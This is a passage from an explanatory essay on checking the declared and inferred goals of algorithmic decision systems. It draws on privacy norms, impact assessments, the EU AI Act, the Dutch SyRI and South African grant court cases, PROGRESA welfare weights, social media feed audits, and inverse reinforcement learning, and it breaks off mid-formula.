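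The same steps apply to the clinic's software if the order of treatment replaces the flow of information. The software breaches the queueing norm, so the presumption is against it. The shorter average wait counts in its favour. But patients with complicated conditions would learn that they always wait longest, and if quick cases kept arriving they might wait all day. Some would stop coming, and they are probably among the sickest, so the goal could defeat the purpose of the clinic. Setting a maximum wait would address much of this objection and keep some of the reduction in the average wait.

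Nissenbaum favours established norms because she presumes that they reflect a settled compromise between many interests. She admits that critics may find this naive, since practices can also become established because powerful people like them, and she hopes that the evaluation will expose the "tyranny of convention". But the evaluation may never take place, because the procedure in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, by Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, ends the analysis if a practice conforms to the relevant norm. The software that imitated past lettings would conform, so a reviewer who followed the procedure would let it through.

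In *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, van de Poel (2022) makes a similar complaint in reply to a proposal to extend the approach from privacy to technological change in general. Van de Poel argues that the approach's conservatism may be a problem when technology reinforces historical injustices. The remedy is to also evaluate practices that conform to existing norms, at least where the norm burdens one group. Nissenbaum (2019) allows for this, since she says that an evaluation need not begin by comparing a practice with an older one. People still have to agree on what a setting is for, and Nissenbaum notes that they disagree about whether medicine should put prevention before cure.

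### Finding out what the norm is

People in a waiting room may queue out of habit or conviction, so watching them isn't enough to identify a norm. Bicchieri's definition suggests asking them whether they know of a rule, how many others they think follow it, what they think others expect of them, and, to distinguish a norm from a habit, what they would do if the others stopped.

Researchers on privacy often use vignettes, which are short descriptions of cases that vary one detail at a time. The lecture slides *Contextual Integrity* give the example of asking whether a professor may tell the head of department about a student's poor attendance without the student's consent. Changing the recipient or adding consent shows which details matter. According to Nissenbaum, two large studies of this kind found that descriptions with missing details are ambiguous, and that people fill the gaps in different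 ways. But asking people what is acceptable measures only their own views. Such a survey would have found that the Oregon landlords all approved of letting to unmarried couples, but it would have missed their belief that half of their colleagues did not.

### Judging facts and judging norms

The wording of a question can also change whether people see a breach. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for a block of flats and rules for online comments. Each code listed three features, any one of which counted as a breach. Under the pet code, for example, a dog was unsuitable if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive-looking.

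The team collected 2,000 pictures or comments for each code and recruited 3,373 people online to label them. One group said which features were present without seeing the code, and the researchers used those answers to work out whether each item broke it. Another group read the code and said directly whether each item broke it. Twenty people from each group labelled each item. Since the code depended only on the features, the two methods should have given the same result.

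Factual descriptions produced more violations than direct judgements under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The groups differed significantly on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, and on 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about. Another group learned the setting, such as an office or school, before describing the features, and its labels still differed significantly from the direct judgements.

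Balagopalan and colleagues then trained models on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct judgements. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people had found none. Accuracy fell by about as much as it did when 20% to 40% of the labels were corrupted, or when 50% to 95% of the data was thrown away.

The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge, perhaps because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, can harm somebody. They did not test this explanation, and it does not fit the results well, because the gaps were larger for dogs and meals than for people's clothes and comments. The size of the gaps may not carry over to real systems, because the participants were online workers in the United States and Canada and the team chose items that arguably had at least one forbidden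 feature.

Still, the study gives a reviewer good reason to ask people directly about breaches. At the clinic, the reviewer would show people cases and ask whether someone jumped the queue, rather than count how often a later arrival went in first. That count would include times when a patient gave up her turn to a feverish child, which few people would call a breach.

### Choosing norms by the values they promote

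One might try to justify norms by deriving them from a society's values. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) treats this as an optimisation problem. Its norms are obligations, permissions and prohibitions that a policy-maker could enact, so they are closer to legal rules than to Bicchieri's social norms.

For each value *v* and action *a*, the method needs two numbers between −1 and 1: α⁺, for how praiseworthy it is to perform the action, and α⁻, for how praiseworthy it is not to. An obligation to perform the action promotes the value by (α⁺ − α⁻)/2. A prohibition promotes it by the negative of that amount, and a permission by a fraction of it that the policy-maker chooses. Each value also has a weight *r*(*v*). The score of a set of norms Ω is

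score(Ω) = Σ promotion(*v*, *n*) × *r*(*v*), summed over every norm *n* in Ω and every value *v*.

Standard software then finds the set with the highest score that contains no incompatible or redundant norms.

Serramia and colleagues illustrate this with people who find litter in their way. Their society ranks civility above timeliness, and their formula turns this ranking into weights of 2 and 1. The last column below shows what happens if civility has a weight of 1.2 instead:

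| Candidate norm | Promotes civility by | Promotes timeliness by | Score, civility at 2 | Score, civility at 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must clear litter in one's path | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.02 |
| Must clear all litter in sight | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| May kick litter aside | −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.2 |

With a weight of 2, the best choice is a duty to clear litter from one's path. With 1.2, every candidate scores below zero, so the best choice is to enact none. Civility ranks above timeliness in both cases, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which norms to enact. Serramia and colleagues accept that there is no universal way to turn a ranking into weights.

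They also have to assume that the society as a whole has such a ranking and that the policy-maker knows it. For every pair of values, the ranking must place one above the other or rank them equally, and it must contain no cycles. If people rank the values differently, somebody has to combine their rankings first. Serramia and colleagues call finding a society's values an open problem. Later work, such as *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025), addresses it.

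Their example with real data uses the 2017 European Values Study, a survey of attitudes, to decide whether Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic should permit adoption by same-sex couples and justified divorce. The two values are religion, weighted by the share of respondents who said religion was important to them (72% in Albania), and permissiveness, weighted by the share who said it was not (28% in Albania). The judgements come from each group's answers about same-sex parents and divorce. The method recommends permitting both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania.

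Serramia and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. Each group's judgement appears to be its average answer. If so, multiplying it by the group's share and adding the results gives the average answer of all respondents. The values then have no effect on the recommendation, which follows average opinion. In a segregated town, the same calculation could have led to a recommendation to ban mixed housing.

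## Checking a goal that has been declared

A reviewer who has found a norm and can defend it still needs something to compare it with, namely a statement of the system's goal from the people responsible for it. The check then has five steps:

1. Obtain the goal in writing, including the target variable, the formula and its weights, the constraints and the threshold.
2. Name the norm, with evidence that people hold it and that it applies to these decisions.
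3. Find cases where the goal and the norm lead to different decisions.
4. Ask whether the difference is justified. The norm may be at fault, as it was with segregated housing.
5. Record who made this judgement, and why.

The check covers only the goal an organisation has declared. A system may pursue a different goal in practice, and finding that out takes other methods.

### The matrix of interests

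Krüger and Lischka suggest that developers draw up a "matrix of interests", which lists a system's possible goals alongside the groups with a stake in each. Their example is software that assigns hospital patients to beds. It could be designed to maximise occupancy, maximise income from insurers, provide the best care or protect the hospital's reputation.

They do not say who supports each goal, but the likely groups are easy to infer. As an added test case, suppose one bed is free and three patients could have it. The first needs a planned hip operation (4 days, for which the insurer pays €8,000). The second has pneumonia and is in the most danger (8 days, €4,000). The third is waiting for a place in a rehabilitation clinic (30 days, €6,000).

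| Goal | Likely to favour it | Could lose by it | Who gets the bed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest occupancy | Managers who must justify the number of beds | Emergency patients who arrive when the hospital is full | The rehabilitation patient, whose long stay means fewer gaps between patients |
| Most reimbursement | Owners and the finance department | Insurers, and patients whose treatment pays badly | The hip patient, at €2,000 a day |
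| Best care | Patients, families, doctors and nurses | Patients whose treatment can wait | The pneumonia patient |
| Reputation | Managers and owners | Patients likely to die, if hospital rankings count deaths | The hip patient |

If the norm is that the patient in most danger goes first, only the goal of best care satisfies it in this case. The hospital might reply that hip operations pay for the ward where it treats pneumonia. That could be a good justification, but the reviewer should check the accounts and ask whether the hospital could keep most of the income under a constraint that nobody in danger waits for a bed. It also matters whether the hospital's own board or somebody outside accepted the justification, since the board benefits from the money.

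A hospital could try to avoid all this by declaring that its goal is "excellent care for everyone", which conflicts with no norm. Critics of such checks can fairly say that many declared goals will be too vague to fail. But if two people read the declaration separately and can't work out who gets the bed in the test case, the hospital has not completed the first step, and the reviewer can send the declaration back without going any further.

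Krüger and Lischka describe the matrix as an idea, not an established method, and ask how to prevent one-sided descriptions. For example, a hospital that filled in the matrix alone could easily forget the emergency patients in the first row, because they are not yet its patients.

### Impact assessments

The matrix could form part of an algorithmic impact assessment, in which an organisation describes, before it puts a system into use, the system's purpose, the people it will affect and the harm it might do. *Algo.Rules: Rules for the Design of Algorithmic Systems*, a voluntary code that the Bertelsmann Stiftung and the think tank iRights.Lab launched in 2019, calls for such an assessment. It asks organisations to document the objectives they considered and the values behind them, and to repeat the assessment at intervals if the system learns or its setting changes often. A record of the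 rejected objectives is especially useful because it shows a reviewer that the organisation had a choice.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to assess a system by completing a questionnaire before they start using it, and to publish the results. Departments must explain why they want to automate the decision, whether they considered alternatives without automation, and what trade-offs they made between their clients' interests and the programme's objectives. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels require stricter safeguards.

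Answering the question about trade-offs comes close to stating the weights in the objective. But a department can frankly describe a trade-off that most people would reject and still go ahead. This is why the main objection to impact assessments is that they may produce paperwork without consequences. Whether they do depends on who can read the paperwork and what those readers can do about it.

### What the law requires in December 2026

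The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal duty to write a goal down. Technical documentation for a high-risk system must include what the system is designed to optimise for and how much its different parameters matter. High-risk systems include those that authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. The Act also requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it.

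Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems such as those that decide on benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

| Duty | What it covers | Who sees the answer | In force now? |
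| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, documentation of high-risk systems | What the system is designed to optimise for | Regulators | No |
| AI Act, fundamental rights impact assessment | How the operator will use the system, whom it may harm, and how the operator will respond | Regulators | No |
| AI Act, documentation of general-purpose models | What the model is designed to optimise for | Regulators, on request | Yes, since August 2025 for new models |
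| Digital Services Act, recommender systems | The main parameters, and the reasons for their relative importance | Users, in the terms and conditions | Yes |
| Canada's directive | Reasons for automating, alternatives and trade-offs | The public | Yes |

The existing duty for general-purpose models, such as large language models, will not help much with a particular decision system, because the developer's documents do not cover what an office uses the model for.

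The impact assessment has a different gap. It covers the people affected, the risks to them, human oversight and complaint arrangements, but it does not require the operator to defend the goal. A hospital could complete it by describing its reimbursement goal, listing the risks to patients with pneumonia and appointing somebody to handle complaints, without defending that goal.

Some simple systems may fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. These systems can still do great harm, as the South African case below shows.

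European data-protection law already applies to many of these systems. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, confirms that the AI Act leaves this law in place. Krüger and Lischka explain that the law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic, scope and intended effects of automated decisions that have serious consequences for them. They consider it too narrow because software that only makes recommendations often has much the same effect.

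The Digital Services Act gives the public more information for checking a declared goal than the AI Act does. Suppose a social network says it shows people the most relevant posts. Krüger and Lischka point out that the network could measure relevance by the number of reactions to a post, how long people spend reading it or the variety of people who share it. These are very different goals, and a list of the main parameters should let users tell which one the network has chosen. Such lists can go out of date. At the time of their paper, Google's search engine used more than 200 variables and the company changed it hundreds of times a year. But a company needs to update its declaration only when the main criteria or their order of importance change.

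There is little evidence yet on whether organisations will comply with the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, because those duties do not apply yet. The slow progress on technical standards is not encouraging. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the bodies writing the standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. These delays were one reason the duties were postponed.

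### Proportionality and the Dutch fraud system

Courts have a well-developed method for the fourth step, justification. When a government measure interferes with a right, courts in many countries apply a proportionality test. They ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim, whether it is suitable for achieving that aim, whether it is necessary or something less intrusive would do, and whether the benefit is in fair balance with the intrusion.

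The Hague District Court (2020) applied a test of this kind to SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. SyRI linked records from bodies such as municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax office, and produced a "risk report" on anyone it marked as worth investigating. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data. The government told the court that the model gave points for each indicator of risk, with more points for rarer ones, and that people above a cut-off became potential hits. The government would not disclose the indicators or the model.

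Several civil society groups and two individuals argued that the law violated the right to private life. The court did not set out its reasoning under the four usual headings, but it fits them well enough:

| Question | The court's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Legitimate aim? | Yes. Nobody disputed it. |
| Suitable? | SyRI was not unsuitable, and the government did not have to prove in advance that it worked. |
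| Necessary? | The claimants suggested stricter checks when people apply for benefits, but did not show that these would be enough. |
| Fair balance? | No. The law was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. |

So the court accepted the goal but rejected the means. It noted uncontested estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud, and found a pressing need to act. It also said it was not the court's task to decide for itself how much weight to give the competing interests.

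But "the goal" here is only the stated purpose. The indicators, their points and the cut-off belong to the optimisation goal, and the court could not say whether that goal was acceptable because it never saw them. A government can almost always state an aim that nobody would reject, such as fighting fraud, so the first question of a proportionality test will seldom catch a bad optimisation goal. In this case the fourth question did much of what a check on the goal would do, because the government had to answer for what it had hidden.

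Because of the secrecy, people could not defend themselves against a risk report, and the government had no duty to tell them that one existed. The court also could not check whether the model singled out people for being poor or having an immigrant background. This was a serious concern because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. No independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began. An advisory group gave an opinion, but its members came from organisations with an interest in fighting fraud. The fifth step of the check is therefore to ask who made the judgement.

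The government's reason for secrecy was that people would change their behaviour if they knew the indicators. This reason is stronger for some indicators than for others. The court quoted examples that the legislature had considered. In one, a benefit claimant's tax records show savings that the welfare office does not know about. If claimants learn of this check and declare their savings, the system has achieved its purpose. In another, somebody rents several garages and registers several vehicles in a short time. Those are only signs of undeclared work or income, and a fraudster who knew about them could register the vehicles in someone else's name.

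Companies also want secrecy to protect their software from competitors. Algo.Rules therefore proposes that outside bodies audit systems thoroughly while respecting business confidentiality. The same arrangement could work for fraud indicators. The Hague District Court did not rule this out, since it objected to the lack of insight into the model "without further legal safeguards to compensate". However, a confidential audit is weaker than publication because the public has to trust the auditor.

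Krüger and Lischka discuss another way around secrecy, which researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute proposed. The operator tells each person the smallest change that would have led to a different decision, such as the income at which a bank would have granted a loan. This may help someone challenge a decision or get a better one next time, but it reveals little about the goal. A bank that wants to avoid bad debts and a bank that wants wealthy customers could give the same applicant the same answer.

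According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final. This came six years after the law was introduced.

### South Africa's relief grant

The South African High Court could see much more of the system it had to judge. The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 to help people without work during the pandemic, and now pays R370 (about $23) a month to adults of working age who cannot support themselves. The agency that runs it checks applicants against government databases, then checks their bank accounts and refuses anyone who received more than R624 that month. The target variable is the month's deposits, which stand in for a person's means, and the threshold is R624.

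Deposits are a poor proxy for income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) notes that a deposit might be a loan, or money the applicant is holding for someone else. An applicant who collected R700 from neighbours for a funeral would fail the test even if she had no income. The databases were also unreliable. The claimants cited research suggesting that the system wrongly rejected about 4.5 million of the 13 million eligible people, partly because the employment data was more than a year old.

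In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the judge agreed that the state may use safeguards against fraud, waste and mistaken payments, but found that it had used these particular checks for an "ulterior purpose", to reduce the number of recipients and save money. The government accepted that about 18.3 million people had too little to live on, but budgeted for only 10.5 million.

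The court in Twala mainly considered whether the rules were reasonable and rationally connected to the purpose for which Parliament had authorised the grant, rather than applying the four-part proportionality test. The rationality test is usually easier for a government to pass, because a rule can be rational even if a better method was available. But a system fails the test if it shuts out the people it is supposed to help. The court struck down the bank and database checks and the online-only application rule. It kept the application form's questions about how people support themselves, since the answers could help to establish their financial means.

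This court accepted the stated purpose, but it rejected two parts of the optimisation goal as well as the means. It replaced the target variable by ruling that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and it declared the R624 threshold invalid because the amount had fallen behind the cost of living. It left the new amount to the government, which it told to produce a plan within four months.

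The finding of an ulterior purpose is the weakest part of the court's reasoning. The National Treasury denied any such purpose and argued that a check can reduce the number of recipients simply by excluding people who don't qualify. At one point the judgment says that the purpose of the online application "has the result" of reducing uptake, which confuses an effect with an intention. Better evidence is that the state kept using databases that both sides accepted were unreliable, and warned that a narrower definition of income could raise the cost of the grant to R60 billion a year. This shows that the state knew about the errors and had a financial reason to tolerate them, but it doesn't quite show that the state introduced the checks in order to cause them.

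The judgment also partly answers the complaint about paperwork. Twala relied on an earlier Constitutional Court ruling that a government must disclose the research behind a social policy, the alternatives it considered and the reasons for its choice. The state could not explain why the threshold no longer followed the official food poverty line, or how it had arrived at a R20 increase in the grant, and both gaps counted against it. The Dutch government lost for a similar reason. A duty to document a goal can therefore have consequences if a court can treat missing documents as a failure to justify the goal.

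Those consequences can be slow to arrive. The state appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant could cost up to R139 billion a year, while the judges asked whether an online system was fair to people without phones (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The claimants told the court that the agency's databases had an error rate of 33% and that 99% of applicants' appeals failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The High Court had found that the rules barred people from submitting new evidence on appeal. Most of them therefore had no way to show that the database was wrong, so the 99% figure is weak evidence that the original refusals were correct.

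*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the appeal court had still not ruled by 25 November. About 8 million people were receiving the grant, and its amount was still R370, which the High Court had declared invalid 22 months earlier. The government has also delayed a permanent basic income support policy, because it designed the policy around the grant's rules and may have to revise it. The appeal judges could reject the finding about the state's motives and still uphold the ruling against the bank and database checks, because those checks exclude eligible people regardless of why they were introduced.

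## Inferring a system's values from its decisions

South Africa's High Court concluded that the government had wanted to save money, although the government denied it. The judge based this partly on how the grant's checks affected applicants. Economists infer values from decisions more systematically. They work out which values would have led to the decisions, without relying on what the people in charge say they value.

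A programme may rank a group first because its designers care more about that group or because the group gains more from the help, so the ranking alone is not enough to infer the designers' values. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, developed a method for telling these two reasons apart.

### Separating benefit from favour

Suppose a household in group A would gain 10 from a programme and a household in group B would gain 6, and the programme serves A first. Let *w*(A) and *w*(B) be the welfare weights, which say how much one unit of gain counts when it goes to each group. If the programme serves households in order of weight times gain, then

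10 × *w*(A) ≥ 6 × *w*(B), so *w*(B) ≤ 1.67 × *w*(A).

Serving A first is therefore consistent with weighting A's gains more heavily than B's, weighting them equally, or weighting B's up to about 1.67 times as heavily as A's. Someone could accuse the programme of favouring A even if it weights B's gains 1.5 times as heavily.

More comparisons narrow the range. If another household in group B would gain 8, and the programme puts it ahead of the household in group A, then B's weight must be at least 1.25 times A's. With thousands of households, an analyst can estimate the weights instead of just setting limits on them.

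The full method allows for several kinds of benefit and for mistakes. The value of helping household *i* is

Δ*S*ᵢ = *w*(*x*ᵢ) × (*b*₁Δ*v*ᵢ₁ + *b*₂Δ*v*ᵢ₂ + … + *a*), where

- *x*ᵢ stands for the household's characteristics, such as its income, and *w*(*x*ᵢ) is its welfare weight
- Δ*v*ᵢ₁, Δ*v*ᵢ₂ and so on are the changes that the help makes to each outcome, such as the household's consumption or its children's health
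- *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on are the values of one unit of each outcome
- *a* is the value of giving the help regardless of any measured effect.

The household's position on the list, *z*ᵢ, depends on Δ*S*ᵢ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is a random error that covers mistakes and poor measurement.

The analyst first uses an experiment to predict the changes for each household, then finds the values of *w*, *b* and *a* that make the observed list most likely. This calculation treats the list as a series of picks. The probability that household *i* is the next pick is exp(Δ*S*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(Δ*S*ₖ) over every household *k* still waiting. The likelihood of the whole list is the product of these probabilities.

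This works only if some characteristic affects how much a household gains but not how much weight its welfare gets. Otherwise the analyst could set every *b* to zero and explain the whole list by welfare weights. For their Mexican data, Björkegren and colleagues used details of who lives in the household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, and assumed that officials had no reason to care about these details in themselves.

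### Mexico's PROGRESA programme

PROGRESA began in 1997 and paid poor Mexican households an average of 197 pesos a month, then about $20. Within poor communities, the programme used a score based on characteristics such as housing, occupation and language to decide which households were eligible. The programme suits the method because the government introduced it in stages, starting with 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and adding the other 186 in 2000. By comparing the two groups, Björkegren and colleagues estimated that the programme raised household consumption by about 16% and slightly reduced young children's sick days, but hardly changed school attendance. Consumption rose more in indigenous households than in others.

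They then fitted weights to the ranking of 7,767 households, once ignoring these benefits and once taking them into account. They also surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 about who should get such help. The table converts their estimates into multiples, so 1.10 means 10% more weight than an otherwise similar household gets:

| Characteristic | Weight if benefits are ignored | Weight once benefits are counted | Residents' answers |
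| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indigenous | 1.83 | 0.84 | 1.07 |
| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| One more member | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| Head of household finished middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.94 |

The programme ranked indigenous households higher on the list, yet the weight inferred from the list is about 16% lower for them than for similar households (95% confidence interval 4% to 20%). The paper gives 17.4% because it treats the logarithm of the weight as a percentage. A simulation in the paper helps explain the lower weight. If the programme had weighted everyone equally, indigenous households would have ranked much higher than they did, because their gains were larger.

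The lower weight on indigenous households is not a secure finding, because it becomes a higher one when the researchers value every extra peso of consumption equally instead of every percentage rise, or when they use only the record of who was eligible instead of the full ranking. In both versions the weight is still smaller, relative to the others, than the ranking suggests. It is therefore safer to conclude that the ranking exaggerates how far the programme favoured indigenous households. The extra weight on poorer, larger and less educated households appears in almost every version.

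PROGRESA's documents emphasised the health and education of poor children, but in the fitted model, health and schooling account for less than 1% of the programme's value. Higher consumption accounts for 45% and the payment itself for 55%. Because households choose how to spend the money, the model's weight on consumption measures how far the value implied by the ranking exceeds the value households place on consumption. Björkegren and colleagues call this paternalism, and the residents they surveyed also supported some paternalism.

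Nobody chose these weights, so the figure for health and schooling doesn't prove that the officials were insincere. Officials built the score to predict which households had low incomes, before the experiment had shown who would gain most. The weights are the values an official would have to hold to choose this ranking while knowing its effects. Björkegren and colleagues accept that officials may have had different beliefs about the benefits. Officials who cared equally about everyone but underestimated how much indigenous households would gain could have produced the same list.

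Even so, people can correct the weights once they see them. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports that residents mostly share the programme's values but favour indigenous households. "Mostly" overstates the agreement, because residents' answers on income and household size are too uncertain to establish any preference, and they would penalise schooling far less than the programme did. They also answered a quarter of a century after officials designed the score. When the government revised the score in 2003, the implied weight on indigenous households became slightly higher than on others, matching the residents' preference, but the extra weight on poorer households shrank.

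The method has three requirements, and many decision systems will fail at least one. The analyst needs to know how much each person gains, which is hard to estimate without a randomised trial. People's gains must also vary, because if everyone gained equally, the analyst could not use the list to separate the weights on people from the weights on outcomes. Somebody also has to decide which characteristics and outcomes the model may include. If a programme is racially biased and the analyst leaves race out, the results may show a preference about income instead.

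VoxDev suggests that a local group could audit a proposed vaccine allocation and take the results to a public hearing without officials' permission. The group would still need good estimates of who benefits. Analysts have applied similar reasoning to the allocation of donor lungs, where medical records help supply such estimates.

### What people click on and what they say they want

A social media feed also ranks things, and its users can say directly whether they like the results. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a February 2023 audit of the Twitter (now X) feed with 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed,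 so they could separate the algorithm's choices from the user's choice of accounts. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers vary (a difference of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium):

| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones |
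| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Yet that feed showed them political tweets that they wanted less.

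This audit tests a target variable, engagement, whereas the Mexican study recovers hidden weights. The audited algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or looking at it for at least two minutes. If the feed is meant to show people what they want, engagement is a proxy for that, much as cost was a proxy for illness in the American health programme.

People disagree about whether users' answers are the right standard. Economists have traditionally put more trust in what people do, because survey answers may not predict behaviour and may reflect what participants think the researcher hopes to hear. Other researchers argue that clicking and lingering are partly automatic, and that people are more thoughtful when asked what they want. For example, a user may reply to a post because it is infuriating, which is weak evidence that they want more like it.

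Milli and colleagues tested the alternative by re-ranking each person's roughly twenty tweets according to that person's answers and keeping the top ten. The new list was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's. But nearly all the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. A feed that follows users' stated wishes could please them and still breach a norm of civility towards opponents.

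The researchers also tested a version that used hostility to break ties, putting less hostile tweets first. It greatly reduced hostile content without making the feed more one-sided. Somebody has to choose and defend the norm against hostility, because it comes from neither users' clicks nor their answers. Users' stated wishes are good evidence about whether a feed gives them what they want, but they leave out everyone else the posts affect.

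The re-ranking results are only suggestive, because engagement ranking had already picked about half of the twenty tweets. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might find polite ones from the other side that people would be happy to read. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

A newer audit used a different standard, the users' own values. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users in 2024 about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values that posts express. They compared the two with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical and −1 if they are opposite. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values moderately well, with an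 average correlation of 0.30, but posts that the algorithm promoted conflicted slightly with those values, at −0.15. The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

The values that the algorithm promoted most were obeying rules, the security of society and tradition. An observer could infer that somebody had designed it to spread conservative values, but Epstein and colleagues suggest that the cause could be the weight it gave to replies. In the code the company published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Democrats in the study tended to reply to posts that conflicted with their values, so an algorithm designed only to get replies would show them more of these posts. The evidence for this explanation is thin, as replies made up just 6.8%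 of the engagement events, and the researchers say it still needs a causal test. But the explanation shows how a political goal and a commercial one could produce similar feeds.

### The underdetermination argument

This problem arises for any attempt to infer a goal from behaviour. The general argument is:

1. An outsider can see only the decisions that a system makes.
2. Any set of decisions fits more than one goal.
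3. The goals that fit can differ in ways that matter, for example in what the system would do if conditions changed.
4. So an outsider can't learn from decisions alone which goal a system has.

Mathematicians have proved the second premise. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the simplest case, a goal that gives every decision the same score, so any behaviour is optimal. Sensible goals can also be impossible to tell apart from behaviour alone.

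Suppose that 80% of patients with some illness recover if a hospital admits them and 50% recover at home. One system earns 10 points for each recovery, so admitting a patient is worth 8 points on average and sending the patient home is worth 5. Another system earns 8 points for each admission and 5 for each patient it sends home. Both admit everyone they can, so nobody can tell them apart from their decisions. Then an infection spreads through the wards, and only 30% of admitted patients recover. Admission is now worth 3 points on average to the first system, which starts sending patients home. The second keeps admitting them because its points don't depend on recovery.

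Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods for inferring preferences from behaviour, give the general form of this example. Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the score for taking decision *a* in situation *s*. Then the goal

*r*′(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + β Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *h*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*)

leads to exactly the same decisions. Here *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that situation *s*′ comes next, the sum runs over every possible next situation, β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later scores count for less, and *h* is any function that gives each situation a number. In the hospital, *h* is 10 for a patient who has recovered and 0 for everyone else, and β is close enough to 1 to ignore. Since *h* can be anything, infinitely many goals fit. The match depends on the probabilities, however, which is why the infection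 broke it.

The hospital also supports the third premise, but many differences between goals don't matter. Doubling every score changes no decision under any conditions. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about new conditions are the same for every goal that fits the observed decisions. So a reviewer should ask whether the remaining goals disagree about the question at hand. In the example of groups A and B, serving A first is consistent with many weights, but it rules out a weight on B of twice the weight on A. A reviewer who only wants to know whether equally ill patients get equal help can compare the patients without knowing the goal.

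The first premise is the easiest to change, because outsiders can often get more than a record of past decisions, for example by watching the system under different conditions. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two sets of decisions made under sufficiently different conditions normally determine the goal, apart from a constant added to every score. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sets out exactly how different the conditions have to be. The two sets can come from different decision-makers, such as two hospitals, but only if both have the same goal, which is risky to assume. PROGRESA's original and revised scores implied different weights, so an analyst who assumed they shared a goal would have been mistaken.

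Reviewers can also create the conditions themselves. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines how much more an observer can learn by choosing the situations. This is more practical with software than with people, since a reviewer can submit records for a thousand invented patients in an afternoon. In the hospital example, it would be enough to give both systems data showing that admitted patients had stopped recovering. If a system doesn't take recovery rates as an input, that is also informative.

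### When the system may be making mistakes

All of these results assume that the system pursues its goal competently, perhaps with some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed what happens without that assumption. They describe behaviour as

π = *p*(*R*),

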